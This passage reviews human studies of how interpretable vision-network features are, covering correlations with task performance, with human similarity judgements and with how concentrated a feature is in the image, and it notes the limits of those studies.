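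*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test that also gave people two options. They saw images that strongly activated a feature and chose which of two other sets came from the matching feature in another domain, such as another model. When the researchers' score rated features as well matched, people's odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times those for features from models trained without any matching. The test measures whether people can recognise a similarity between sets of images, even if they can't name it.

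#### Capability and similarity to people

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people understood a network's features and how well the network performed on three visual tasks. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six networks are too few to establish this. The correlations were between -0.48 and -0.60 for classification accuracy, and between -0.54 and -0.77 for accuracy in dividing images into labelled regions. These figures would also fit a real trade-off between the two. For the third task, grouping the parts of individual objects, the correlations were close to zero.

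People understood features better in networks that matched human judgements about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset of human judgements. On another, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and were not statistically significant. Matching human judgements about fine distinctions, such as how similar two butterfly species are, did not predict interpretability. It also made no clear difference whether a network's maps highlighted the regions that people attend to.

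A network can therefore use the same part of an image as a person and still respond to something there that people do not understand. Colin and colleagues (2021) also distinguished between where a network responds in an image and what it responds to there, when their maps failed to help people predict how a network would classify foxes.

People could locate and describe a network's features more easily when those features were active in small, well-defined areas, such as an ear. This concentration was the best predictor, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. When a feature is spread over half the picture, people have to guess what its parts have in common. People were much better at locating features in DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, than in DINOv2. However, the researchers did not vary concentration while keeping everything else the same, so they could not show that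 it caused the difference.

Neither task measured whether understanding a feature is useful. Someone might correctly describe a feature as "pointed ears" and still be unable to tell when the network will mistake a fox for a dog. The researchers could have tested usefulness by giving one person's description to someone else and asking that person to predict the network's answers.
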